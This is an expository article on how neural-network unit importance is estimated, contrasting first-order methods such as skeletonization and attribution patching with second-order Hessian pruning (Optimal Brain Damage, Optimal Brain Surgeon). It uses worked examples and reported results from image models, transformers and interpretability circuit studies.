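# First-order attribution patching and second-order Hessian pruning: two ways to choose which units of a neural network matter

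## Predicting what happens when a unit is removed

An importance score estimates how much a neural network's behaviour would change if one of its units, such as a neuron or a connection between neurons, were removed. The direct way to get the score is to remove the unit, run the network again and compare the results. Doing this for every unit in a large network is slow, so since the late 1980s researchers have predicted the change from derivatives, which a computer can calculate for all the units together. Some methods use only first derivatives, while others use second derivatives, which take more computation but in principle describe the change more closely.

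People who want a smaller network that still works use these scores to prune it, which means deleting the lowest-ranked parts and usually retraining the rest. Interpretability researchers use the highest-ranked parts to learn what causes a given behaviour, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they leave the network intact. The two uses began together in 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky complained in *Skeletonization* that anyone who opens up a network sees only "a big pile of goo", and proposed a single score for both purposes.

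Any such score depends on three choices: what to remove, what to put in its place, and which number to read afterwards.

### Units and gates

A unit here is any part of a network that one can remove as a whole. In an image network, it may be a neuron or a channel (a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across the picture). In a transformer, the design behind current language models, it may be an attention head, which carries information from one position in the text to another, or a feature that researchers have extracted from the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, allow a unit to be anything from a single neuron to an entire layer. The older pruning methods often work on parts smaller than units, the single weights, each the strength of one connection, but the same mathematics applies to both.

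Mozer and Smolensky defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without it minus the error with it. They gave several reasons why large outgoing weights do not show that a unit is important. The effects of large weights can cancel. The neurons that receive the unit's output may be near saturation, so that more input hardly changes their activity, or may have only weak connections onward. And a unit whose activity barely varies could be replaced by a constant.

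To write removal as algebra, they put an imaginary multiplier on each unit's output. This is the gate:

$$o_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,\alpha_i\,o_i\Big)$$

Here $o_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, $f$ is the neuron's nonlinear function and $\alpha_i$ is the gate. At $\alpha_i = 1$ the unit works as usual, and at $\alpha_i = 0$ the rest of the network receives nothing from it. Nobody trains the gates or builds them into the network. They let us treat removing unit $i$ as moving $\alpha_i$ from 1 to 0, so we can compute the slope at $\alpha_i = 1$.

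### What goes in the unit's place

Ablation removes a unit while the network runs by overwriting its output with another value. The simplest form is zero ablation, which is equivalent to closing a gate as above. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary value because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, an activation of zero has no special meaning. If a unit's activity barely varies, zeroing it can severely degrade the network's performance and make the unit look vital, whereas mean ablation, which substitutes the unit's average over a dataset, does almost no harm. Resample ablation substitutes the unit's value on another, randomly chosen input.

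Li and Janson explain why the choice of replacement value matters. Overwriting a unit deletes the information it carried about the input, which is the loss one wants to measure. But the new value can also mislead the later layers, either because it belongs to a different input or because it is inconsistent with the other values they receive, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. To keep spoofing small, they use gradient descent to search for the optimal constant, the fixed value that does the least damage on average. They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median attention head or layer block, the damage under the optimal constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation and 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation. The optimal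 constant does the least damage of any fixed value by definition, but the ninefold gap is large enough to mean that most of what zero ablation measured there was spoofing.

The gate carries over to any replacement. If $A$ is the unit's normal output and $r$ the replacement, let the network receive

$$\alpha A + (1-\alpha)\,r$$

so that $\alpha = 1$ leaves the unit alone and $\alpha = 0$ puts $r$ in its place. Zero ablation is the case $r = 0$.

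In work on language models the replacement usually comes from a second prompt, and the technique is then activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
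3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one unit's activation with the stored clean one.

If "Paris" comes back in the third run, the unit matters for producing the answer. The second prompt gives the experimenter control that plain ablation lacks. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so units that handle English or locations in general have similar activations in both, and swapping those activations changes little. The method therefore identifies only units that deal with *which* landmark is named. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this also limits the result, which holds only for the difference between the two prompts.

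One can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to see what breaks the answer. The two directions can give different results. Suppose a unit C fires only if both A and B do. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still wrong, but corrupting either one in a clean run breaks it. If C instead fires when either A or B does, restoring one is enough, and corrupting one has no effect because the other still makes C fire. Heimersheim and Nanda liken this second case to the backup heads found in real models, which take over when another head fails and which, in one study they cite, compensated for about 70% of the loss. So even an exact measurement of one unit at a time can understate what that unit normally does, and a derivative that predicted the measurement perfectly would understate it by the same amount.

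### Which number to read

The metric is the number whose change counts as the effect of removing a unit. In pruning it is nearly always the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Interpretability researchers choose among several metrics. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers can use the probability of "Paris", the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution over next tokens has moved from that of the clean run.

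Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Each part of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that sum, so a unit's contribution is roughly the same whatever the other units contribute. Adding 2 to a logit, however, can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Linearity is important here because a first-derivative estimate is exact for a linear function but poor for a curved one.

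The choice of corruption method and metric can change the findings. Zhang and Nanda repeated an experiment on where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. When they added random noise to the subject's name, as the original experiment had, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped in another landmark's name, the peak no longer stood out, and across their settings it was two to five times lower. On the task with the two names, with swapped prompts, they found both heads known to push against the right answer when they measured the logit difference, but only one when they measured probability.

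### One run per unit

Once the choices are made, measuring is simple but slow, because each unit must be removed in a separate run with the others left in place. Mozer and Smolensky put the amount of computation at the number of units times the number of training examples. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla called the same procedure for single weights "prohibitively laborious", and their network had about 2,600 adjustable parameters.

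Current models far exceed that. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, as Nanda calculates in *Attribution Patching*. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat each neuron at each position as a separate unit and count 2.7 billion of them for Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, on one 1,024-token prompt. They define a unit's contribution as an average over many pairs of prompts, which multiplies the number of runs again.

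Derivatives avoid this because backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, computes the slope of the metric with respect to every activation in one backward pass.

### The Taylor series

Everything in both camps comes out of one formula. Let $M$ be the metric and let $u_1, u_2, \dots$ be the quantities one might change, whether gates, weights or activations. Changing each $u_i$ by $\delta_i$ changes the metric by

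$$\Delta M = \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta_i^2 \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j \;+\; \text{higher-order terms}$$

The slope $g_i = \partial M/\partial u_i$ is how fast the metric changes as $u_i$ changes and the other variables stay fixed. All the slopes together form the gradient. The curvature $h_{ii} = \partial^2 M/\partial u_i^2$ is how fast that slope changes as $u_i$ changes, and $h_{ij} = \partial^2 M/\partial u_i\,\partial u_j$ is how fast it changes as $u_j$ changes. The Hessian $H$ is the table of all the second derivatives. It has a row and a column for each variable, so its size grows with the square of the number of variables. For Le Cun and colleagues' small network, it had 6.5 million entries.

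Removing a unit changes its value by $\delta$, which is $-1$ for a gate and $-w$ for a weight with value $w$. For a patched activation, $\delta$ is the new value minus the old. These changes can be large, but a Taylor series is only sure to be accurate for small ones. Zhang and Wang (2026) apply the series to activation patching in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. The first-order estimate is the gradient times the change, and its leading error is $\tfrac12\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$. The remaining error is at most proportional to the cube of the size of the change, provided the Hessian varies smoothly between the old and new values.

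The classic methods differ in which sums they keep.

| Method | Removes or replaces | Gradient term | Own curvature ($h_{ii}$) | Cross terms ($h_{ij}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeletonization | units | yes | no | no |
| Attribution patching | activations | yes | no | no |
| Optimal Brain Damage | weights | no | yes | no |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | weights | no | yes | yes |

Skeletonization and attribution patching are first-order methods, while Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon are second-order. Surveys sometimes mix the two groups. In a survey of neural network compression, O'Neill (2020) covers skeletonization with the two second-order methods instead of in the subsection on first derivatives. He also describes its gates as applying to weights, although Mozer and Smolensky applied them to units.

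Le Cun and colleagues added a second-order term and dropped the gradient term, as did Hassibi and Stork in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, the paper that introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon. They dropped it because training ends at a minimum of the loss, where every slope is zero. In their original forms, skeletonization and Optimal Brain Damage therefore have no term in common, since the first uses only the first-order term and the second uses only the second-order term. The reason for dropping the gradient holds only if the network has reached a minimum. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) lists a negligible gradient among the assumptions of the second-order framework, along with a small change and a Hessian that stays constant along it. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), which prunes language models with second derivatives, notes that the gradient term may not vanish in practice.

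*Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) gives the common view that second derivatives hold more information but take too much computation to calculate in full, while first derivatives are much faster to compute but give slightly lower accuracy.

### A network with two gates

A very small example shows what each term contributes. Take a network with two units, each of which supplies half of the output, and gates $a$ and $b$ on them. The output is $a/2 + b/2$, the target is 1, and the loss is the squared error:

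$$L = \left(1 - \tfrac a2 - \tfrac b2\right)^2$$

With both gates at 1, the output is correct and the loss is 0. Removing one unit lowers the output to 1/2 and raises the loss to 1/4. Removing both raises the loss to 1.

The slope of $L$ with respect to $a$ is $-(1 - a/2 - b/2)$, which is 0 at the starting point, and the same holds for $b$. A first-order score therefore predicts that removing either unit leaves $L$ unchanged. All four entries of the Hessian equal 1/2. For the removal of one unit, $\delta = -1$, and the second-order prediction is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot(-1)^2 = \tfrac14$, which is the exact increase in $L$.

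When both units are removed, the two curvature terms add up to 1/2, which is half the true increase in loss. The cross terms add the other half, $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\right) = \tfrac12$, so the full Hessian gives 1. Removing the first unit raises the loss by 1/4, and removing the second raises it by another 3/4, because the network is already wrong by then and squared error grows faster as the mistake gets larger. Scores that treat each unit alone leave out this interaction.

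If the network stays the same but the metric is now the output $a/2 + b/2$ itself, the metric's slope is 1/2 for each gate and its second derivatives are all zero.

| Metric | Units removed | True change | First-order | Curvature terms only | Full Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | one | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Loss | both | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Output | one | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | both | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

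The last two columns leave out the gradient term, as Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon do. The first-order prediction misses the whole effect on the loss because the gradient is zero at the loss's minimum. It predicts the effect on the output exactly because the output is linear in the gates.

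## The case for first derivatives in pruning

In the two-gate network, the first-order score predicted that removing half of the network would leave the loss unchanged. Even so, researchers have pruned with first-order scores since 1988, often with good results. One reason is that pruning only needs a ranking. If every score is ten times too small, the lowest-scoring units are still the right ones to delete, as long as the units that matter score above those that don't. The other reason is that first-order scores take little compute, since one backward pass scores all the units at once.

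### Skeletonization

In terms of a unit's gate, the relevance that Mozer and Smolensky defined, error without the unit minus error with it, is

$$\rho_i = E_{\alpha_i=0} - E_{\alpha_i=1}$$

To avoid measuring it, they use the definition of a derivative. As $\gamma$ approaches 1,

$$\frac{E_{\alpha_i=\gamma} - E_{\alpha_i=1}}{\gamma - 1} \;\to\; \frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\bigg|_{\alpha_i=1}$$

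They then assume that the two sides are still roughly equal when $\gamma$ is 0. The denominator is then $-1$, so the estimated relevance is

$$\hat\rho_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\bigg|_{\alpha_i=1}$$

On a graph of the error against the gate, this means drawing the tangent at 1 and extending it to 0. For a useful unit, the error falls as the gate opens, so the slope is negative and the relevance is positive. *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks* (Segee and Carter, 1991), which tested the method independently, calls the step from 1 to 0 a "gross approximation".

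The derivative takes little work to compute because the gate enters the network only as a multiplier on the unit's output $o_i$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\bigg|_{\alpha_i=1} = o_i\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial o_i}$$

The forward pass already computes $o_i$, and backpropagation already computes the slope $\partial E/\partial o_i$. The relevance estimate is their negated product, $-o_i \, \partial E/\partial o_i$. Most later first-order methods use this product in some form.

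In practice the derivative fluctuated strongly during training, so Mozer and Smolensky smoothed it with a running average:

$$\hat\rho_i(t+1) = 0.8\,\hat\rho_i(t) - 0.2\,\frac{\partial E(t)}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

The plus sign in their printed formula doesn't fit their definition. An old value counts for about half as much after three more updates. They trained on squared errors but computed relevance from the sum of absolute errors, because the squared error gives poor estimates of relevance once the outputs are close to their targets. The relevance scores therefore needed a separate backward pass.

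To prune, they train the network until every output is within a set margin of its target, delete the unit with the smallest estimate, retrain, and repeat a number of times fixed in advance. They note that this uses only the order of the estimates, and suggest that the sizes might also be useful, because a jump in the smallest remaining estimate could signal when to stop.

Their simplest test, the cue salience problem, has four inputs, one hidden unit and one output. Input A matches the correct output perfectly, so the network needs no other input, but B and C are also correlated with the correct output. The values below are averages over 100 runs with different starting weights.

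| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the correct output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Measured relevance | 5.36 | under 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The estimate ranks A far above the others, which is all that pruning requires here, but the actual effect of removing A is almost twelve times the estimate. This is probably because the trained output lies on the flat end of the sigmoid, the S-shaped function these neurons apply, where slightly weakening A changes almost nothing. Removing A entirely leaves the network with only B and C to predict from. Judged by its weights, B looks more than a third as important as A, but the network barely depends on it.

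In the train problem, a network with seven inputs and one hidden unit learns to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains by features such as a long car or white wheels. Six of the seven features are partly correlated with the direction, and a normally trained network uses nearly all of them, but either of two pairs of features is enough. Mozer and Smolensky cut the inputs from seven to two and ended with one of these pairs in all 100 runs. Random removal would succeed 9.5% of the time, since there are 21 possible pairs. Other trimming procedures they tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

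Mozer and Smolensky also saw the surviving pair as an explanation, a rule that a person could read off the network. They wrote that one may prefer a simple network that is right in 95% of cases to a complex one that is always right. In another experiment, the output had to be on when inputs A and B were both on, and also when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the A-and-B rule and another learned the all-off exception, with average estimates of 1.49 and 0.17. Deleting the exception unit would leave a network that follows only the rule and handles 15 of the 16 possible inputs correctly.

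Trimming also helped networks learn. On a task where two inputs select which of four others to copy, networks trained with four hidden units failed in 17% of runs. Networks that began with eight hidden units and were trimmed to four never failed, and they needed slightly less training in total.

These networks were very small, and the results on them left open whether the derivative was better than looking at the weights. Segee and Carter trained networks of 150 to 250 weights to compute a sine wave, some with skeletonization. The relevance estimate correlated well with true relevance, but so did the size of a unit's weights, which needs no extra backward pass. An unimportant unit can in principle have large weights, but they did not see this in practice. Even in the cue salience network, ranking units by weight size puts A first.

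### Channels in image networks

The comparison looked different on networks with thousands of units. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, took image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them further on narrower tasks such as telling 200 species of birds apart. They expected such a network to contain many channels that the new task did not need. A channel's output is a grid of activations $z_1, \dots, z_M$, one for each position in the picture, and with $C$ as the training loss they score the channel by

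$$\Theta = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} z_m\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_m}\right|$$

They compute this for each example and average the results. The per-example score is Mozer and Smolensky's product of output and slope, averaged over the picture and with the sign removed. They drop the second-order remainder mainly because it takes too much computation, and partly because the networks' activation function, which has two linear pieces, tends to keep it small.

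The first-derivative score averages the absolute value of $y = z\,\partial C/\partial z$ over examples, because after enough training $y$ itself averages to about zero over the dataset. Optimal Brain Damage discards the first-order term for this reason. On single examples, however, $y$ is not zero, because weakening a channel makes some predictions better and others worse. If $y$ follows a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $|y|$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The score therefore measures how strongly the loss on individual examples depends on the channel, even when those effects cancel in the total.

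To test how well this stood in for removal, they removed each of the 4,224 channels of VGG-16, a standard image network, one at a time, and recorded how much the loss changed. They call the resulting ranking the oracle. They did the same for AlexNet, an older and smaller network, then compared several scores that take little compute with the oracle. The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the average correlation within a layer.

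| Network and task | First-order score | Optimal Brain Damage | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

On the four narrower tasks, the first-order score agreed with the oracle better than Optimal Brain Damage did, and much better than weight size. This is the strongest evidence from the period that leaving out second derivatives need not make the ranking worse. However, the comparison somewhat disadvantages Optimal Brain Damage, which estimates the signed change in loss, because the oracle ranks channels by the absolute change. The absolute change was chosen because it worked better in practice. When channels were pruned by their measured effects, deleting those with the smallest absolute change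 kept accuracy higher than deleting those whose removal raised the loss least or even lowered it.

The advantage disappeared for AlexNet on ImageNet, the task it was first trained for. Within layers, the three scores were equally good. Across the whole network, Optimal Brain Damage reached a correlation of 0.72 and plain weight size 0.67, while the first-order score reached only 0.55, even with a correction for differences in scale between layers. Molchanov and colleagues divide each first-order score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. For VGG-16 on birds, this correction raised the first-order score's correlation across layers from 0.14 to 0.73, compared with 0.65 for Optimal Brain Damage without any correction.

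*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* deleted one channel at a time and trained the network briefly after each deletion, with 30 small updates for the bird network. The first-order score kept accuracy highest at nearly every level of pruning, with Optimal Brain Damage slightly behind. Optimal Brain Damage's scores took 30 times as long to compute as the first-order scores in the paper's implementation, though the paper estimates that a better implementation would take only 50% longer. The paper also pruned a network that recognises hand gestures in video, cutting its computation per prediction by a factor of 12.6. After further training, the pruned network's accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 80.7% before pruning. On a small graphics card, a prediction took 85 milliseconds instead of 438.

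In AlexNet on ImageNet, choosing which channels to delete by the first-order score instead of at random improved accuracy by only four percentage points at most, for the same amount of remaining computation. With enough training between deletions, the network recovered from many bad deletions.

Mozer and Smolensky also proposed putting gates on single connections. For a weight $w$, the derivative of the loss with respect to its gate is $w\,\partial L/\partial w$, the weight times its gradient. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) used the absolute value of this derivative to prune a network once, before training the remaining weights. On three image tasks, very sparse networks reached virtually the same accuracy as the full ones. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) used the same score because it works without retraining, which would change the network being studied.

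### Attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the gate to transformers. They studied an English-to-French translation model with 16 attention heads per attention layer, and BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first removed heads one at a time. Of the 96 heads that process the English sentence in the translation model, only 8 significantly changed translation quality when removed, and in half of those cases the quality improved.

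That does not tell us how many heads one can remove together, and trying all the combinations is out of the question. So they ranked the heads by a score and removed them in steps of 10%, lowest first. With a gate $\xi_h$ on head $h$, the score is

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

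where $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output on example $x$ and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over examples. They note that this is equivalent to the score of Molchanov and colleagues, and they too found the absolute value crucial, since without it large positive and negative examples cancel.

The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT 40%, without retraining or a noticeable drop in performance. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. On three other language tasks, BERT could lose 50% or 60% of its heads. With half of its heads gone, BERT ran only 17.5% faster on large batches of text and hardly faster on single examples.

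They also ranked the heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone. Pruning in that order gave worse results than pruning by the derivative, even though the derivative is meant to approximate that measurement. The measured ranking used the signed change in the final score, so heads whose removal improved the score were pruned first. Molchanov and colleagues had found the same disadvantage in signed measurements, and it may explain much of the difference here. In any case, the exact effect of removing one unit is not necessarily the best guide to removing many.

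Finally, they repeated the pruning at every stage of training a smaller translation model. In the first two passes through the data, quality fell steadily as heads were removed, whatever their scores, so most heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass onward, the model kept 85% to 90% of its quality with up to 40% of its heads removed. A first-order ranking is thus more useful late in training than early, at least for heads, even though the average gradient shrinks during training.

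Interpretability researchers soon adapted the score from compression as a baseline for finding circuits, the small sets of units that account for one behaviour. They replaced a head's output with its value on a corrupted input instead of zero (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*).

### First-order pruning in current models

In large language models, even first derivatives take a lot of memory. LLM-Pruner is a widely used method that scores whole heads and neurons with a Taylor expansion. According to *TriSP* (2026), it has to store a gradient for every weight in the model. A later method, LoRAPrune, computes the scores from small add-on matrices instead, so it can prune a model with 65 billion parameters on a single GPU.

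Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, wanted to turn a general model into a small one that does a single job. They put all the parameters that belong to a unit into a group $g$, and where they can afford it they set the whole group to zero and measure the absolute change in the average loss. Where they can't, they estimate it by

$$\left|\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

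where $\theta_i$ is a parameter and the gradient is an average over examples of the job. For a neuron, the group contains its incoming and outgoing weights. The sum over the outgoing weights alone equals the gate derivative from 1988, because each of those weights multiplies the neuron's output. Including the incoming weights counts much of the same removal again, which inflates the scores but need not change their order. Unlike Molchanov or Michel and their colleagues, they take the absolute value only once, after averaging, so opposite effects on different examples do cancel.

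They ablated neurons directly in small networks trained on an artificial logic task, and used the estimate for Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters that they wanted to specialise in Python code. To check the estimate, they compared it with direct ablation on one batch of Python files. The logarithms of the two scores had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream (the transformer's running sum), where the estimate was practically worthless. Removing a neuron changes a few thousand weights in one layer, whereas removing a residual dimension changes every part of the model that reads from it or writes to it, and a linear estimate is unlikely to be accurate for so large a change.

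The 0.80 also needs care because both scores came from the same text. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) measured ablation effects in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on two separate halves of a dataset. For single neurons, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.06, and a neuron's typical effect was smaller than the numerical noise in the measurement. The rankings became reproducible, with a correlation of 0.78, only when Mishra ablated neurons in groups of about 100. A derivative can therefore match a neuron's measured effect on one batch and still be a poor guide to which neurons matter in general. Mishra considers attention heads, which are much larger units, coarse enough to measure one at a time.

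Michaud and colleagues found that pruning worked well for making small specialised models. They first pruned a network that reads handwritten digits so that it recognised only the even ones. Pruning and then retraining reached 97% accuracy with fewer examples and fewer neurons than training a small network from scratch or using distillation, which trains a small network to imitate the large one. They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B and retrained it on Python code, which took much less data than the alternatives to reach a given loss at a given size.

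The first-order scores, however, had little to do with that success. When Michaud and colleagues deleted random parts of Llama-3.2-1B instead of the lowest-scoring ones, the model was worse at first but caught up during retraining. In one setting, with half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions removed, the model pruned by score took 5,365 training steps to return to the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had reached 1.301 by then. Pruning was efficient because it started from a trained model. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the abilities needed for Python are spread over so many neurons that there is no separate set to keep, though they note that their pruning procedure was simple and a better one might do more.

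The choice of units matters far more when the network is not retrained. In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) pruned Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model with about 10 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning about a traffic scene and then plans a path with a separate module. They scored units by the gate derivative exactly as Michel and colleagues did, taking the absolute value for each of 100 driving clips. In the planning module, the lowest-scoring 90% of the channels in the feed-forward layers had 1.8% of the total score. Kim and colleagues deleted 93.75% of these channels, leaving 516 of 8,256 in each layer, and did not retrain. The average error of the best predicted path rose from 0.950 to 0.951 metres. Keeping the same number of channels at random gave an error of 3.466 metres. Choosing channels by weight size did about as well as the derivative on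 the main test but significantly worse on unusual scenes.

In the part of the model that does the reasoning, the ranking depended on which loss they differentiated. They removed about 40% of that part's heads and channels, again without retraining, and compared the pruned models on path prediction and on questions about driving scenes. The unpruned model answered 73.2% of those questions acceptably.

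| Loss used for the scores | Path error (metres) | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | 1.584 | 30.2% |
| Planned path only | 1.008 | 37.0% |
| Both | 0.950 | 68.8% |

A model that answered "yes" to every question would have scored 37.6%. Using both losses required a second backward pass and meant keeping any unit that ranked high on either.

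## The case for first derivatives in interpretability

Kim and colleagues needed two losses to prune their driving model because a unit's score reflects only the abilities the loss measures. Interpretability researchers use this by choosing a metric for one behaviour, such as naming the right city for a landmark, and looking for the units that cause it. A head that handles English grammar should score near zero, even though deleting it might ruin the model.

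Interpretability researchers select a circuit and test it by giving everything outside it the activations from a corrupted prompt, then checking whether the behaviour survives. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) found a circuit of 1,041 of the 3.9 million internal connections in CodeLlama-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters. The circuit evaluated logical expressions correctly 79% of the time, compared with 82% for the whole model, but it would be of no use as a smaller general model.

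Circuit discovery leaves the weights unchanged, so retraining can't make up for a bad ranking the way it did when Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B at random. It doesn't save computation either. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that their techniques generally make the model run slower. Units that push against the right answer also belong in a circuit, because they help explain the model's behavior.

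### Three passes instead of thousands

Activation patching measures each unit in a separate run. Attribution patching, which Nanda developed at Anthropic in early 2022, estimates the results of all those runs from three passes through the model:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store every activation again.
3. Backpropagate the metric through the clean run to get its slope with respect to every activation. (Training uses the slopes with respect to the weights, which stay fixed here.)

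Each unit's score is then the change in its activation times the slope:

$$\widehat{\Delta M} = (A_{\text{corr}} - A_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial A}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

The dot means we multiply the vectors number by number and add up the products. In an example with invented values, a head's output has just three numbers, and the metric, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", is 4.0 on the clean prompt.

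| | First number | Second number | Third number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean output (Eiffel Tower) | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| Corrupted output (Colosseum) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Change | −2 | 2 | 0 | |
| Slope of the metric | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.9 | |
| Change × slope | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0 | −1.6 |

Patching the head would lower the metric from 4.0 to an estimated 2.4. The metric is most sensitive to the third number in the head's output, but that number is the same for both landmarks, so it adds nothing to the score. Actually patching the head would take another forward pass and might give 2.7 instead, because the slope changes as the head's output changes.

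With zero as the replacement, the change is minus the clean output, and the estimate becomes

$$-A\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial A}$$

This is Mozer and Smolensky's 1988 relevance estimate, $-o_i\,\partial E/\partial o_i$, with a head's output vector in place of a neuron's single output. In the example, it is −1.85. The third number now contributes −0.45, because zeroing the head also removes what its outputs on the two prompts have in common.

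The correspondence holds for any replacement $r$. If the network receives $\alpha A + (1-\alpha)r$, the slope of the metric with respect to the gate $\alpha$ is $(A-r)\cdot\partial M/\partial A$. Attribution patching computes the negative of this slope at $\alpha = 1$. It therefore differs from skeletonization mainly in what it substitutes for the unit and the quantity it measures.

Nanda also tried the zero-baseline version on attention weights, which determine how much a head reads from each position in the text. Multiplying each weight by its gradient requires only one prompt, so researchers can use it on any text where a head does something interesting. But without a second prompt, the scores also include the effects of parts of the model that detect that a name should come next. A well-chosen pair of prompts would cancel these effects out.

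One can patch in either direction, and the gradient comes from the run that receives the patch. Nanda's original version puts clean activations into the corrupted run, so it takes the gradient on the corrupted run and subtracts the corrupted activations from the clean ones. Like the two directions of activation patching, the two versions can give different results, in this case because they use slopes at different points.

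A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes, however many units there are. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, this replaces the 120,000 runs needed to patch every head at every position, a roughly 30,000-fold speed-up. Nanda calls the comparison somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would first patch whole layers and then split only the important ones. The advantage grows for finer units, such as single neurons at single positions.

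First-order scores are also convenient because they add up within a layer. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Adding scores across layers can count the same effect twice, because some of the effect of a head in layer 7 may pass through a head in layer 8.

### Why a transformer might be linear enough

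A transformer contains several nonlinear steps, so a linear estimate needs justification. Nanda's main argument is that a good patch is a small change, and every nonlinear step is close to linear over a small enough change. The two prompts differ in one detail, and the patch affects one part of the model directly. Each head and feed-forward layer adds its output to the residual stream, which already holds the outputs of all earlier parts, so replacing one head's output usually changes the total only slightly.

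For a typical head, layer normalisation acts almost like division by a constant. It rescales the residual stream before each layer by an amount that depends on the length of the whole vector, so in principle any change to the stream affects everything in it. But in a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, and a small perpendicular change hardly alters a vector's length.

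The choice of prompts can also help attribution patching. Some heads work like a logical AND of two pieces of information, one about where to look and one about what is there. A derivative varies one thing at a time, so it would miss a behaviour that appears only when both change. If the prompts differ in only one piece, the other is already present and the head depends on a single variable. If they differ in both, patching one activation at a time also fails. Much of Nanda's case is that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching fails too.

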